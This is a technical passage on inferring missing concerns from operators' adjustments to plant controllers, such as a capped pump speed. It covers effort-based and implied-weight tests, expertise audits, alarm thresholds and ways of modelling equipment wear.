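A review goes faster if the people doing it know which clamps are expensive. The standard tool for this is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that an optimiser calculates for each limit. It gives the saving per unit of relaxation, for a very small relaxation. If c is the cap on the pump's speed and the cap is below the best speed, the multiplier is the downward slope of the cost at c:

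λ = −J′(c) = 2(1 − c) − 2wc

With w = 1/9 and c = 0.75, this is 0.500 − 0.167, or about 0.33. Raising the cap by 0.01 would save about 0.0033. If the cap were 0.95, the controller would still choose 0.90, so the multiplier would be zero.

The multiplier of 0.33 overstates the clamp's total cost when applied to the full distance of 0.15. The product is 0.05, twice the true cost of 0.125 − 0.100 = 0.025, because the saving from each further step shrinks to zero as the speed approaches 0.90. Raising the cap only to 0.80 would recover about 0.014, more than half of the total. An engineer who knows this can ask whether the bearing would tolerate 0.80.

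*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) applies both calculations to a refinery's distillation column, whose controller handles 47 variables. It compares the limits that operators had set with the ideal limits in the controller's technical documentation. At one hour in a 48-hour record, seven limits were constraining the optimiser. Four were at their ideal values, and operators had tightened the other three. The researchers read off the multipliers, then solved the problem again with each tightened limit restored. The two methods ranked the limits in the same order and never differed by more than about 7%, because the operators had made only small changes. The change on pump A is much larger, which makes its multiplier misleading.

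The 48 hours also illustrate both sides of the argument about expiry dates. An operator restored one of the three limits after 12 hours, and the researchers recommend a closer look at the other two. Their tool, which the refinery now uses, gives engineers a ranked list with advice such as moving a limit back to its ideal value. But the calculation doesn't account for why the operator tightened the limit. A high price justifies talking to the operator, but not relaxing the limit, because the operator's concern may be missing from the objective that produced the price.

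The cost of the cap can also help estimate how much the missing concern matters to the operator. If the operator knows that the cap raises J by 0.025 and keeps it anyway, avoiding the extra wear at 0.90 must be worth at least 0.025 to that person. If J measures cost per hour, two weeks of the cap cost 8.4, and the operator must expect it to prevent at least that much damage. A more exact estimate requires the stronger assumption that the operator chose 0.75 as the best speed after weighing it against 0.74 and 0.76. In that case, the cost of wear at 0.75 must rise by 0.33 per unit of speed, which cancels the saving from running faster.

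Both conclusions depend on what the operator knew. An operator who picked 0.75 because it is a round number, or who has never seen the cost of lost service, has revealed much less. Showing the price when the operator sets the cap would make the inference sounder but could discourage a cautious operator from protecting a machine. Showing it only at the review avoids that pressure. The price of 0.025 can still be used to rank the cap among the others, and it becomes a lower bound on the operator's concern once the operator has seen it and renewed the cap.

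### Reason codes, free text and interviews

The stated reason is the most useful field for revealing a missing concern, but it is hard to collect well. Hospitals have collected reasons for overrides for years. Prescribing software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that interact, and many systems ask for a reason if the doctor overrides the warning. Researchers can compare that reason with the patient's notes.

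In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, excluded the clinically inappropriate ones, and searched the notes on the remaining 338 overrides.

| Reason the prescriber chose | Overrides | Supported by the notes |
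|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason |

Reasons that described the past proved true more often than promises about the future. Some of the doctors who promised to monitor may have meant it and forgotten. The figures may also be worse than average, since the sample came from the doctors who overrode most often. The last row, "Other", is the most useful for a plant because the notes usually contained a possible reason, often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

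A code's accuracy can also vary with the situation. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined the "inaccurate warning" code in intensive care units. Doctors who chose it were right in 40 of 48 drug-allergy cases and in none of 15 drug-interaction cases. They used the code for only 1% of all overrides. In a plant, an "equipment wear" code that is reliable on pumps may not be as reliable on valves.

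The form of the question also affects the answer. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared two hospital prescribing systems that used the same drug database. One offered a list of reasons and the other an empty text box. The reasons from the list matched those from the text box in only 46% of cases. Operators can't choose a reason that isn't on the list, and if the controller's designers also write the list, they may well omit the same concern again.

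Free text avoids that limit, provided people write something, and it can identify information that the software lacked. In Samal and colleagues' trial, doctors added 98 comments. One wrote "home BP excellent", referring to readings taken at home, whereas the alert used readings from clinic visits. Another wrote "Not PCP", meaning that another doctor was responsible for the patient.

But when the software asks too often, people stop answering properly. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years. Doctors gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which only restates that a doctor overrode the warning. They typed an entry for 0.3% of the overrides, and about two-thirds of those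 entries were meaningless characters.

The specific medical error rates do not transfer to plants, because a doctor overrides a warning and an operator overrides an action. Operators also make far fewer adjustments than the Saudi hospitals had alerts, so a plant has a better chance of getting a considered answer to each question. But a patient's notes often contain the doctor's reasoning, while a plant's database may have no record of an inspection or a telephone complaint. The findings most likely to hold in both settings are that people use vague codes when they are available, that promises are weak evidence, and that an unexplained "other" is worth following up.

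A workable form would have a short list of codes, a line for free text and an option for reasons not on the list. *Integrating mental health into fracture liaison services*, a proposal for clinics that treat people after a fracture, suggests some useful additions. Its scheme for recording why a patient missed a step in treatment allows several reasons at once, includes the source of the information and accepts "unknown" as an answer. Nobody has tested the scheme, but each part suits a plant. An operator may slow a pump because of both the bearing and the complaints, and "heard it myself" is different evidence from "the day shift told me".

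Engineers should compare the operator's stated reason with any relevant plant measurement. If the reason is a worn bearing, the bearing's temperature or vibration may confirm it. A mismatch does not prove the operator was wrong, since a person standing next to the pump may notice something the sensor misses.

Interviews yield the most detail but take the most time, so a plant should save them for adjustments that are expensive, judging by the price of each clamp, that several operators repeat, or that carry the code "other". Boder recommends that engineers interview several shift operators while designing a controller, asking how each runs the unit by hand, which limits they watch and what they do when the plant approaches one. The same conversation works after an unexplained clamp, preferably within a few days, while the operator still remembers the shift. It should start with what the operator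 saw or heard, because asking first whether the cap was meant to save energy suggests an answer.

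## Testing whether known features explain the adjustment

While an adjustment is on hold, engineers can test whether the controller's existing features explain it. If they do, the algorithm can learn from the adjustment; otherwise, someone needs to talk to the operator. The operator's stated reason may already show which is the case, but it can be vague or missing, so independent evidence is useful.

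Such evidence can come from how the operator made the change, whether the change agrees with decisions on other equipment, or what happened to the plant afterwards. Each source misses some concerns that the others can reveal.

### The effort test

Bobu and colleagues first presented the effort test in 2018 and extended their approach to demonstrations in 2020. It estimates how well a robot's known features explain what a person does to it. The researchers use the same exponential model as before, with β in place of k:

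P(u | w, β) ∝ exp(−β J(u))

Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues, who call β the situational confidence, infer it together with the weights w. They assign a probability to each combination of β and w, and update these probabilities after each human input. If some set of weights makes the person's choice nearly optimal, the probability concentrates on those weights and on high values of β. If the choice looks poor under every set of weights, the probability moves to low values of β, which suggests that a feature is missing. The weight vector needs a fixed length, because doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the probability of every choice unchanged.

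This joint inference is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so the researchers use a shortcut for corrections. They assume that the person first decides which feature values to bring about and then looks for an easy way to do it. Effort beyond the minimum is then a sign that the person wanted something else as well. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ (|u_H|² − |u_H*|²))

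Here u_H is the person's input and u_H* is the smallest input that would have produced the same feature values. Now k is the number of handles, the separate things the person can move, and λ is the weight of the effort penalty. If d is the difference in the inner brackets, the likelihood of the input is proportional to β^(k/2) exp(−βλd), and the estimate is the β that maximizes this likelihood.

For example, suppose an operator can change a pump's speed and its ramp limit, which is how fast the speed may rise or fall. Energy and lost service depend only on the speed. With two handles and λ = 1, two possible moves give these results:

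| Move (speed, ramp limit) | Effort made | Least effort for the same features | Difference | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −3) | 25 | 16 | 9 | 0.11 |
| (−4, −1) | 17 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the operator could have reached the same energy and service with the move (−4, 0). The large change to the ramp limit affected neither feature, so the low β of 0.11 suggests the operator had another reason for it, such as protecting a bearing from sudden speed changes. The smaller change could be a slip.

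The numbers have no meaning on their own. If the control screen showed the ramp limit in units half as large, the first move would become (−4, −6) and β would fall to 0.03. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare each β with the values they obtained from corrections whose purpose they already knew. From that comparison, and from the size of the feature change, they calculate the probability p that the known features explain the correction. They then multiply the standard correction update by it:

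new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the correction − features before)

The algorithm makes the full update when p is 1 and no update when p is 0. A p of 0.1 has the same effect as a step size ten times smaller. Scaling the update therefore only slows learning, and an algorithm that counted the same clamp in every control cycle would still end up at 0.75.

The cap on pump A shows a more basic weakness of the effort test. The operator can adjust only the pump's speed, which determines both features. No smaller move would have produced the same energy and service, so the difference in the formula is zero and β is infinite. The full joint inference has the same problem, because an energy weight of 1/3 makes 0.75 the best speed. The effort test can detect a missing concern only if the operator changes something that the known features don't measure. Adding more features to the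 objective makes detection less likely, because it leaves fewer moves unexplained.

Effort also means something different on a plant, since pushing a robot arm further takes more force but typing 0.75 is no harder than typing 0.85. To use the formula, engineers would have to treat |u_H|² as the operator's reluctance to depart from normal settings. This is plausible for an experienced operator, but nobody has tested it.

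### Experiments with the effort test

In one of three robot-arm studies by Bobu and colleagues, each with 12 people, each person pushed the arm once during a task to correct a particular feature, such as the height above the table or the tilt of a cup. The arm did not learn from the push. The researchers later calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of the features. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained corrections β stayed close to zero, while for explained ones it varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others. Unexplained corrections also changed the known features noticeably, so an algorithm that learned from all of them would have changed weights that were already right.

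In the next study, the robot updated its weights while people corrected it. It carried a cup too high above the table in some tasks and held the cup at the wrong angle in others, and in half of the tasks it had no feature for the fault. The researchers compared the scaled update with the standard one by measuring regret, the difference between the feature values of the robot's motion and those of the motion people had been asked to teach. On unexplained corrections, the scaled update had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during learning. On explained corrections, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update, but they didn't find the robot better at completing or understanding the task. This is to be expected, since avoiding a wrong update doesn't teach the robot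 what the correction meant.

The remaining study used demonstrations, in which people guided the arm through the whole task of moving a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the algorithm assigned low confidence to every set of weights.

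The researchers then repeated the second request with the person in a different starting position. Some of the motions that avoided the person's body now also kept well away from the laptop. For one of these demonstrations, the algorithm assigned high confidence to the weights for avoiding only the laptop. It had mistaken the person's concern for their clothes for concern about the laptop, and β did not reveal the error. Other people took the shortest path around their own bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the algorithm still slightly favored the laptop explanation, though with less confidence than when people had intentionally avoided the laptop.

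Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that the robot may still do its original task well using the other feature. That is true as long as the laptop and the person stay where they are, just as the wrong energy weight was harmless until the controller applied it to pump B. They propose more varied human input as a remedy, since a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration is unlikely to fit many different ones.

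The test can also give a low β when no feature is missing. The robot's table feature added up the distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best demonstration would have dropped the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, and single demonstrations were not enough for the algorithm to infer confidently what they wanted. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the table feature. An operator who cares about energy but brings a pump down in stages could look just as inconsistent. Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

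### What has changed since 2020

Later work in the same research line has the robot ask better questions instead of learning less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β for demonstrations with one for each feature. A feature's β is near zero if the person did not attend to that feature while demonstrating. The researchers detect this from scatter in the demonstrations. For example, if someone keeps a cup upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances, the demonstrations probably contain little information about the laptop. To set the threshold for scatter, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

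In a study with 12 people and a real arm, having the robot name the feature improved the learned objective by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of outcomes in the test set. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. But part of this advantage came from the analysis, because the algorithm gave extra weight to the named feature only when the robot had named one. When the researchers applied that weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

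*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes a method that asks people to choose between two motions instead of demonstrating again. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about poorly taught ones, and picks pairs of motions that differ in the poorly taught features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13% after five questions. A study with 12 people also found a clear benefit, but the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study did not test how well those features can be identified. In simulations where the list was wrong, the method discarded good information and had to recover it through more questions.

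Both 2026 methods start from a list of candidate features and find the ones that people taught badly, but they do not look for a concern missing from the list. On pump A they could even be falsely reassuring, because an operator who holds the speed between 0.74 and 0.76 produces very little scatter in energy or service, so both features would look carefully taught. Merker and colleagues still cite the papers on situational confidence for flagging input that a robot's hypotheses cannot account for. The newer work extends the situational confidence method in a different direction and does not replace it for that purpose.

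### The implied-weight test

Pump A and pump B have the same objective, so an operator who cares only about energy and service should treat them alike. The implied-weight test checks this. Engineers calculate the energy weight that would make each of the operator's choices optimal, w = 1/u − 1, and see whether a single weight could fit them all. Suppose operators have set each pump by hand on three separate occasions:

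| | Speeds chosen | Implied energy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |
| Pump B | 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 |

The weights from pump A look consistent with each other, as do those from pump B, but the two averages are 0.22 apart, about 14 times the typical scatter within one pump. No single weight fits both pumps, so either the operators apply different priorities to two identical pumps or something other than energy and service affects one of them.

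Imprecision doesn't explain the gap. If operators round speeds to the nearest 0.05, the speed they actually prefer could be up to 0.025 above or below the recorded one. A difference that large changes the implied weight by about 0.04 on pump A and 0.03 on pump B, far too little to close the gap of 0.22.

Situational confidence gives the same answer if engineers estimate it from the pooled records. In the exponential model, the operator's speeds follow a bell curve around the best speed, with a variance of 1/(2β(1 + w)). Fitting that curve to the three speeds from pump A gives a β of about 5,600. Fitting it to all six speeds gives a best speed of 0.825, which nobody chose. It also lowers β to about 70, and that drop is the warning sign. The cap passed the effort test because that test looked at one decision at a time. The check by Milli and colleagues fits separate weights to each order, so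 it also misses the problem unless someone then compares the weights.

The test needs enough independent decisions. If the pump made no difference, every split of the six speeds into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of the 20 possible splits separate the low speeds completely from the high ones, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in ten. With five decisions for each pump, the probability falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Here too, one cap counts as one decision, however long it lasts.

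The operators must also have chosen the speeds themselves. If the algorithm had already learned a weight of 1/3 from pump A and applied it to pump B, both pumps would run at 0.75 and the records would agree. Holding the adjustment preserves the disagreement that reveals the problem. Hours in which an operator watched pump B run at 0.90 and left it alone are also useful, but they are weaker evidence because operators don't correct a tolerable speed, even if it isn't the best one.

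When the objective has several weights and operators can adjust only a few variables, one adjustment no longer determines the weights. If pressure had its own term in the pump's objective, many combinations of energy and pressure weights would make 0.75 the best speed. Engineers can instead fit one set of weights to all the adjustments and measure the suboptimality that remains. For the six speeds above, each decision is about 0.007 worse than the optimum under the best single weight, and almost optimal when each pump has its own weight.

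The test misses any concern that affects every record equally. If customers complain about brown water and operators slow all the pumps that feed the old mains, the records from those pumps will all give a similarly high energy weight. Comparing the same pumps before and after the complaints began would show the change, if the plant kept the older records. The same comparison is needed when an inspection affects the whole site.

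Disagreement can also arise because pump B is less efficient than documented, or because one shift runs pump A and another runs pump B. Grouping the weights by operator, season and equipment shows where the disagreement occurs. If it occurs with the same machine on every shift, the machine is probably the cause.

### Testing for information outside the features

An operator who slows a pump because its bearing sounds wrong has information that the controller lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to detect such information without knowing what it is. They ask whether an expert's judgement still helps to predict an outcome once all the recorded features are taken into account. In symbols, the hypothesis they try to reject is

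Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where X is the recorded features, Ŷ is the expert's prediction and Y is what actually happened. The statement means that among cases with identical features, the prediction and the outcome are unrelated.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Measure the experts' total error on these cases.
3. Make many artificial copies of the data. In each copy, toss a coin for every pair to decide whether its two predictions change places.
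4. Count the share of copies in which the error is as low as in the real data, with ties decided by a coin toss. This share is the p-value.

If the experts used only the recorded features, swapping their predictions within a pair should not change the error on average. If swapping usually increases the error, the experts must have known something else that distinguished the two cases.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated the doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or return to hospital after being sent home. The recorded features were the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Overall, the doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, whereas admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. The doctors were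 less accurate partly because they preferred to admit too many people rather than miss a serious case.

Even so, the doctors had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44. In 42 of these, the doctor had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home (p < 0.001). Some of the doctors' information may have come from asking about blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. Similarly, a plant operator's adjustments may contain information that the controller lacks, even if the controller usually picks better settings.

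Only pairs in which both the decision and the outcome differ affect the result, and they can be rare. The hospital data had six among 100 pairs, five in the doctors' favour and one against. An artificial copy has a lower error than the real data only if it swaps the one unfavourable pair and none of the other five, which has a probability of 1/64. It ties with a probability of 6/64. Counting half the ties gives 4/64, or 0.0625, close to the 0.061 that the researchers found by simulation. A plant with a few dozen clamps a year could easily have too few useful pairs.

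Poor matching is another difficulty. Two hours on a plant never have exactly the same flow, pressure and temperature, and a small mismatch can make predictions look informative when they are not. Alur and colleagues show that mismatches can raise the risk of a false alarm by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε measures the worst mismatch. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 could add 9.5 percentage points to that risk. Engineers can reduce the problem by sorting measurements into broad bands, as the risk score does, and by matching on a few important features. Alur and colleagues say their procedure does not extend naturally to large numbers of features.

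### When the adjustment changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues' test is for predictions, and they warn that they do not consider decisions that affect the outcome. The hospital suited the test because a specialist usually decided later whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. On a plant, an operator who suspects a bearing is failing also slows the pump to protect it, which may prevent the predicted failure.

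This can hide an operator's knowledge. Suppose a worn bearing has a 40% chance of failing within a month at a speed of 0.90 and a 10% chance at 0.75, while a sound bearing has a 10% chance at either speed. The operators recognise every worn bearing by its sound and cap those pumps at 0.75. Capped and uncapped pumps then fail at the same 10% rate. The audit finds no sign of the operators' expertise because the caps prevented the extra failures that would have revealed it.

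The audit could also lead to the opposite error, of crediting operators with special knowledge they don't have. If operators capped pumps at random and the outcome was low pressure downstream, the caps would still predict the outcome very well, because slow pumps deliver less water.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to actions meant to change the outcome. They studied advisers at Georgia State University who helped students stay on course for a degree, using software that flagged students at risk. After accounting for the features available to an algorithm, they found five types of advice that were still related to students' later results. They estimated that advisers plausibly targeted about two-thirds of their interventions using information the software did not have.

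Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that an expert targeted an action well, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show this. For this reason, they also read the advisers' comments, which mentioned personal circumstances, money problems and career goals. A plant can use operators' stated reasons for held adjustments in the same way.

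A plant can also avoid part of the problem by choosing an outcome that the adjustment cannot affect. For a suspected bearing fault, a technician could take a vibration reading with a handheld instrument just before the cap takes effect, and take the same reading on a similar pump that nobody wants to cap. The operator's decision then serves as a prediction about the bearing's current condition, and slowing the pump afterwards can't change the reading. This works only if somebody already has an idea what to measure.

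Even a sound positive result does not prove that the objective lacks a feature. An operator who speeds up a pump before a football match has information that isn't in the data, but the purpose may be to maintain service, which the objective already includes. If so, the controller needs a better demand forecast. The audit also cannot detect a concern that does not affect the chosen outcome. If operators slow the pumps for an inspection and the visit goes well, what happens to the equipment won't distinguish those days from others.

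### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these tests produces a number, and someone has to decide which values should prompt an engineer to talk to the operator. Bobu and colleagues' rule raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every set of weights. They suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated examples, which accounts for the arbitrary scale of β but not for the consequences of mistakes for the plant.

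The costs for pump A follow from the earlier figures. A false alarm means that the operator really did want to save energy, and pump B stays at 0.90 while the engineers find out. This costs 0.03 an hour, so if it takes 200 hours to settle the question, the loss is 6. A missed alarm means that the algorithm learns the wrong weight and slows pump B for no reason. This costs 0.025 an hour, so if nobody notices for 90 days, the loss is 54. If p is now the probability that a concern is missing, an alarm is worthwhile when

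p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

which here is 6/(6 + 54), or 0.10. The engineers should ask about the cap even if they think it 85% likely that energy explains it.

The result depends mostly on how long mistakes last. If the plant reviewed its learned weights every two weeks, a missed alarm would cost only 8.4 and the threshold would rise to 0.42. The number of pumps matters less, because with twenty pumps a wrong weight and a delay in learning a right one both do more damage. If a wrong weight could lead to equipment damage or a breach of a water-quality limit, the cost of a miss has to include that, and the threshold may become so low that every adjustment needs an explanation.

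Engineers can turn this probability into a threshold for β by using past adjustments whose reasons they have confirmed. Suppose a plant has 100 of them, all on equipment with at least two handles, and that 20 turned out to involve a missing concern. The figures in this table are invented:

| Alarm if β is below | Missing concerns caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
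| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 660 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 10 | 384 |
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 288 |
| 3 | 19 | 60 | 414 |

A threshold of 1 has the lowest cost, although most of its alarms are false. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1 adds 24 alarms, of which four are real, more than the required 10%. Raising it again to 3 adds 31 alarms, of which only one is real. Asking about every adjustment would cost 480 and never asking would cost 1,080, so a plant that cannot yet calibrate a threshold is much better off asking every time than never asking.

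With only twenty confirmed cases, a test that catches 18 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so engineers should recalculate the table as more reasons come in. They also need to investigate a random sample of adjustments that raised no alarm. Otherwise, the confirmed cases will come mostly from alarms, and they won't be able to estimate how many concerns the test misses.

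False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. Operators who are asked too many needless questions may start giving pointless answers, as doctors did at the Saudi hospitals with millions of alerts. Running several tests raises more questions. If three independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. Engineers should therefore set the thresholds by the combined false-alarm rate.

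Finally, the software should distinguish tests that found nothing from those that had no chance of finding anything. On pump A, the effort test gives an infinite β because the pump has only one handle, so the software should record the result as "not tested" rather than "explained". The probability of a missing concern then stays at its starting value, which is 20% if pump A resembles the plant's past cases. That is above the 10% threshold, so the engineers should talk to the operator.

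## Choosing a form for wear, complaints and inspections

Suppose the engineers learn from the operator who capped pump A that its bearing is worn. They then have to decide how the controller should represent wear. They can add a penalty that the controller trades off against energy and service, set a hard limit that it must never cross, or add a context variable, which records a condition that changes how much a feature matters. They can also leave wear to people, in which case the controller follows each adjustment but never makes one because of wear on its own.

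### Four forms on one pump

A simple cost for wear is v u², where v is its weight. The operator's choice of 0.75 fits if v is 2/9, because the energy and wear weights then add up to 1/3. But if this cost applied to every pump, it would slow pump B too, just as the wrong energy weight did. It needs a context variable b, which is 1 while a pump's bearing is worn and 0 otherwise:

J(u) = w u² + (1 − u)² + b v u²

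The best speed is now 0.75 for pump A and 0.90 for pump B. Pump A returns to 0.90 once a crew replaces the bearing and someone resets b.

A hard limit of 0.75 while b is 1 gives the same speeds as the cost on an ordinary day. But if a fire raises the weight on service from 1 to 2, the cost allows pump A to speed up to 2/(2 + 1/3), or about 0.86, while the limit still holds it at 0.75. The cost is the right form if running faster only shortens the bearing's life, but a bearing that could seize needs the limit. Engineers can find out which applies by asking the operator whether anything would justify running the pump faster.

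It also matters which term b changes. Engineers could have let b triple the energy weight instead of adding a term for wear, with the same result today. But if the price of electricity doubled, the tripled weight would slow pump A to 0.60, while the separate term would slow it only to 0.69. The separate term is better because a worn bearing does not make electricity more expensive. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) makes a similar separation for robots. One function adjusts each feature to the context, and the weights only set the trade-off between the adjusted features. An algorithm can learn such a function, but for a single bearing an engineer can write it by hand.

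Five questions help to choose between the forms:

1. Does the plant measure the concern, or something close to it? If not, a person has to tell the controller when it applies.
2. Does it build up? If so, the controller needs a running total as well as the latest reading.
3. How long after the cause does the effect show?
4. What ends it?
5. Should the controller act on it at all?

An inspection needs two columns, because the word covers two very different situations.

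| | Wear | Complaints | People entering a vessel | A regulator taking samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured? | Indirectly | Only when someone calls | Yes | The date is usually known |
| Builds up? | Yes | Deposits in the pipes do | No | No |
| Delay | Weeks to years | Hours for the water, months for the deposits | None, but cooling takes time | None |
| Ends with | Repair | Clean pipes | Everyone out of the vessel | The end of the visit |
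| Should the controller act? | Yes | On flow, not on the number of calls | Yes | No |
| Form | Cost that depends on health, with a hard limit near failure | Limit on flow increases; people investigate calls | Hard limit with dates | Human decision, barred from learning |

### Wear as a running total

The energy a pump used yesterday has no effect on today's best speed, but yesterday's wear does. *Energy-Aware Integrated Proactive Maintenance Planning and Production Scheduling* (2026) uses a linear model in which a machine's health, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls with work and recovers with maintenance:

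health next = health now − a × (work done) + r × (maintenance time)

Here a is the health lost per unit of work and r is the health restored per unit of maintenance time.

A running total can show that a cap is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose pump A's bearing wears at a rate proportional to the cube of the speed and would last another 10 days at 0.90, or about 17 days at 0.75. The shutdown is 14 days away, so the operator's cap of 0.75 is safe, but the bearing would also last until then at 0.80, which would cost 0.111 an hour instead of 0.125. Alternatively, after a week at 0.75, the pump could run at 0.85 for the second week. The controller should propose these speeds to the operator rather than adopt them, because the operator ordered the cap and the wear rate is only an estimate.

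Plants rarely measure wear itself, so engineers use stand-ins. Valve travel (the sum of all a valve's movements) and the number of motor starts measure use. Engineers can calculate both from ordinary control records, but these measures would not reveal a bearing that is failing early because it was fitted badly. Vibration is a better guide to the bearing's present condition.

Vibration depends on speed as well as wear. Slowing pump A to 0.75 may reduce its vibration, and a controller that treats vibration as a direct measure of wear may then register the bearing as recovered and request a higher speed. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) addresses the same problem in the compressors that supply air to aircraft cabins. Their surge margin, the distance from unstable flow, shrinks over thousands of flight hours, but it also varies strongly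 with how hard the compressor is working. The method therefore filters the readings by operating condition and averages them over longer periods. For pump A, engineers could limit comparisons to vibration readings taken at the same speed. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) adds another safeguard. It estimates a machine's hidden condition from several noisy sensors, and the estimated wear can only stay the same or get worse as the machine runs.

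Leaving out a health variable can make a controller's predictions wrong as well as its objective. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) describes a gas-separation process whose adsorbent gradually loses its activity. The optimiser's model had no variable for activity, so it kept predicting 92.67% purity while the actual purity fell to 91.81%. A check on the plant triggered retraining about 65 cycles before purity would have fallen below its 90% limit. But after one version of the retraining, purity at the new operating point started at 98.3% and fell to 88.56%, below the limit, as the adsorbent decayed further. The model gave a single prediction between those two values. Training only on data representing the end of the decay worked better, with an error of 0.64 percentage points at that stage. This is a reasonable fallback when nobody can measure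 health, although it makes the controller more cautious than necessary until the decay is complete.

When a health measurement is available, the controller should receive it as an input. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) tested this on simulated robots with weakened joints. A controller that received each joint's health consistently outperformed one trained on the same weakened joints without that information. Likewise, training a plant controller on data from many worn pumps would not give it the current condition of pump A.

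### A pump controller with a cost for wear

Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a large pump that stores energy by moving water uphill. The pump must draw an agreed average power over each five-minute block. A conventional controller does this by moving guide vanes that regulate the flow. A learned controller adjusts only the pump's speed, keeping it within 4 Hz of its rated 50 Hz so that the conventional controller can always compensate.

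The researchers built a degradation index from three stand-ins for wear, calculated every second:

index = 1.00 × |change in power|/(80 MW) + 0.05 × |change in vane opening|/0.004 + 0.70 × efficiency loss

Power swings stress the motor windings, vane movement wears the actuators, and running at speeds away from the most efficient one promotes erosion. The design combines several of the forms above. The index is a penalty in the learned controller's reward, the controller also takes a smoothed version of the index as an input, and a hard limit caps how fast the vanes move.

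| | Power error, normal schedule (MW) | Index, normal schedule | Power error, demanding schedule (MW) | Index, demanding schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | 0.191 | 0.0134 | 1.164 | 0.0156 |
| Learned, without the index | 0.218 | 0.0157 | 0.290 | 0.0188 |
| Learned, with the index | 0.300 | 0.0036 | 1.179 | 0.0068 |
| Model-based optimiser, with the index | 0.616 | 0.0060 | 1.295 | 0.0120 |

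Compared with fixed speed, the learned controller with the index reduced degradation by 73% on the normal schedule and 56% on the demanding one, but it had a larger power error, especially on the normal schedule. The learned controller without the index made degradation 17% and 21% worse than fixed speed, respectively. On the demanding schedule, it also tracked power far better than any other controller, so a plant that judged controllers only by power error would have picked the one that caused the most wear. But the controller without the index could also make small changes to the guide vanes, so the missing index may not explain the whole difference.

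These percentages describe a calculated index, and nobody measured wear on a real machine. They also depend on the test. When Kwon and colleagues varied the severity of the simulated efficiency losses, the advantage over fixed speed was only about 20% on the normal schedule and 40% to 48% on the demanding one. The severities they tested included the original setting, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on.

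The smoothed input loses 2% of its value every second, so half the effect of a power swing is gone after 34 seconds. It can show how rough the last few minutes have been, but not whether a bearing is old. For pump A, engineers would need a running total of wear that never fades and that someone resets after a repair.

### How travel time sets the lag for complaints

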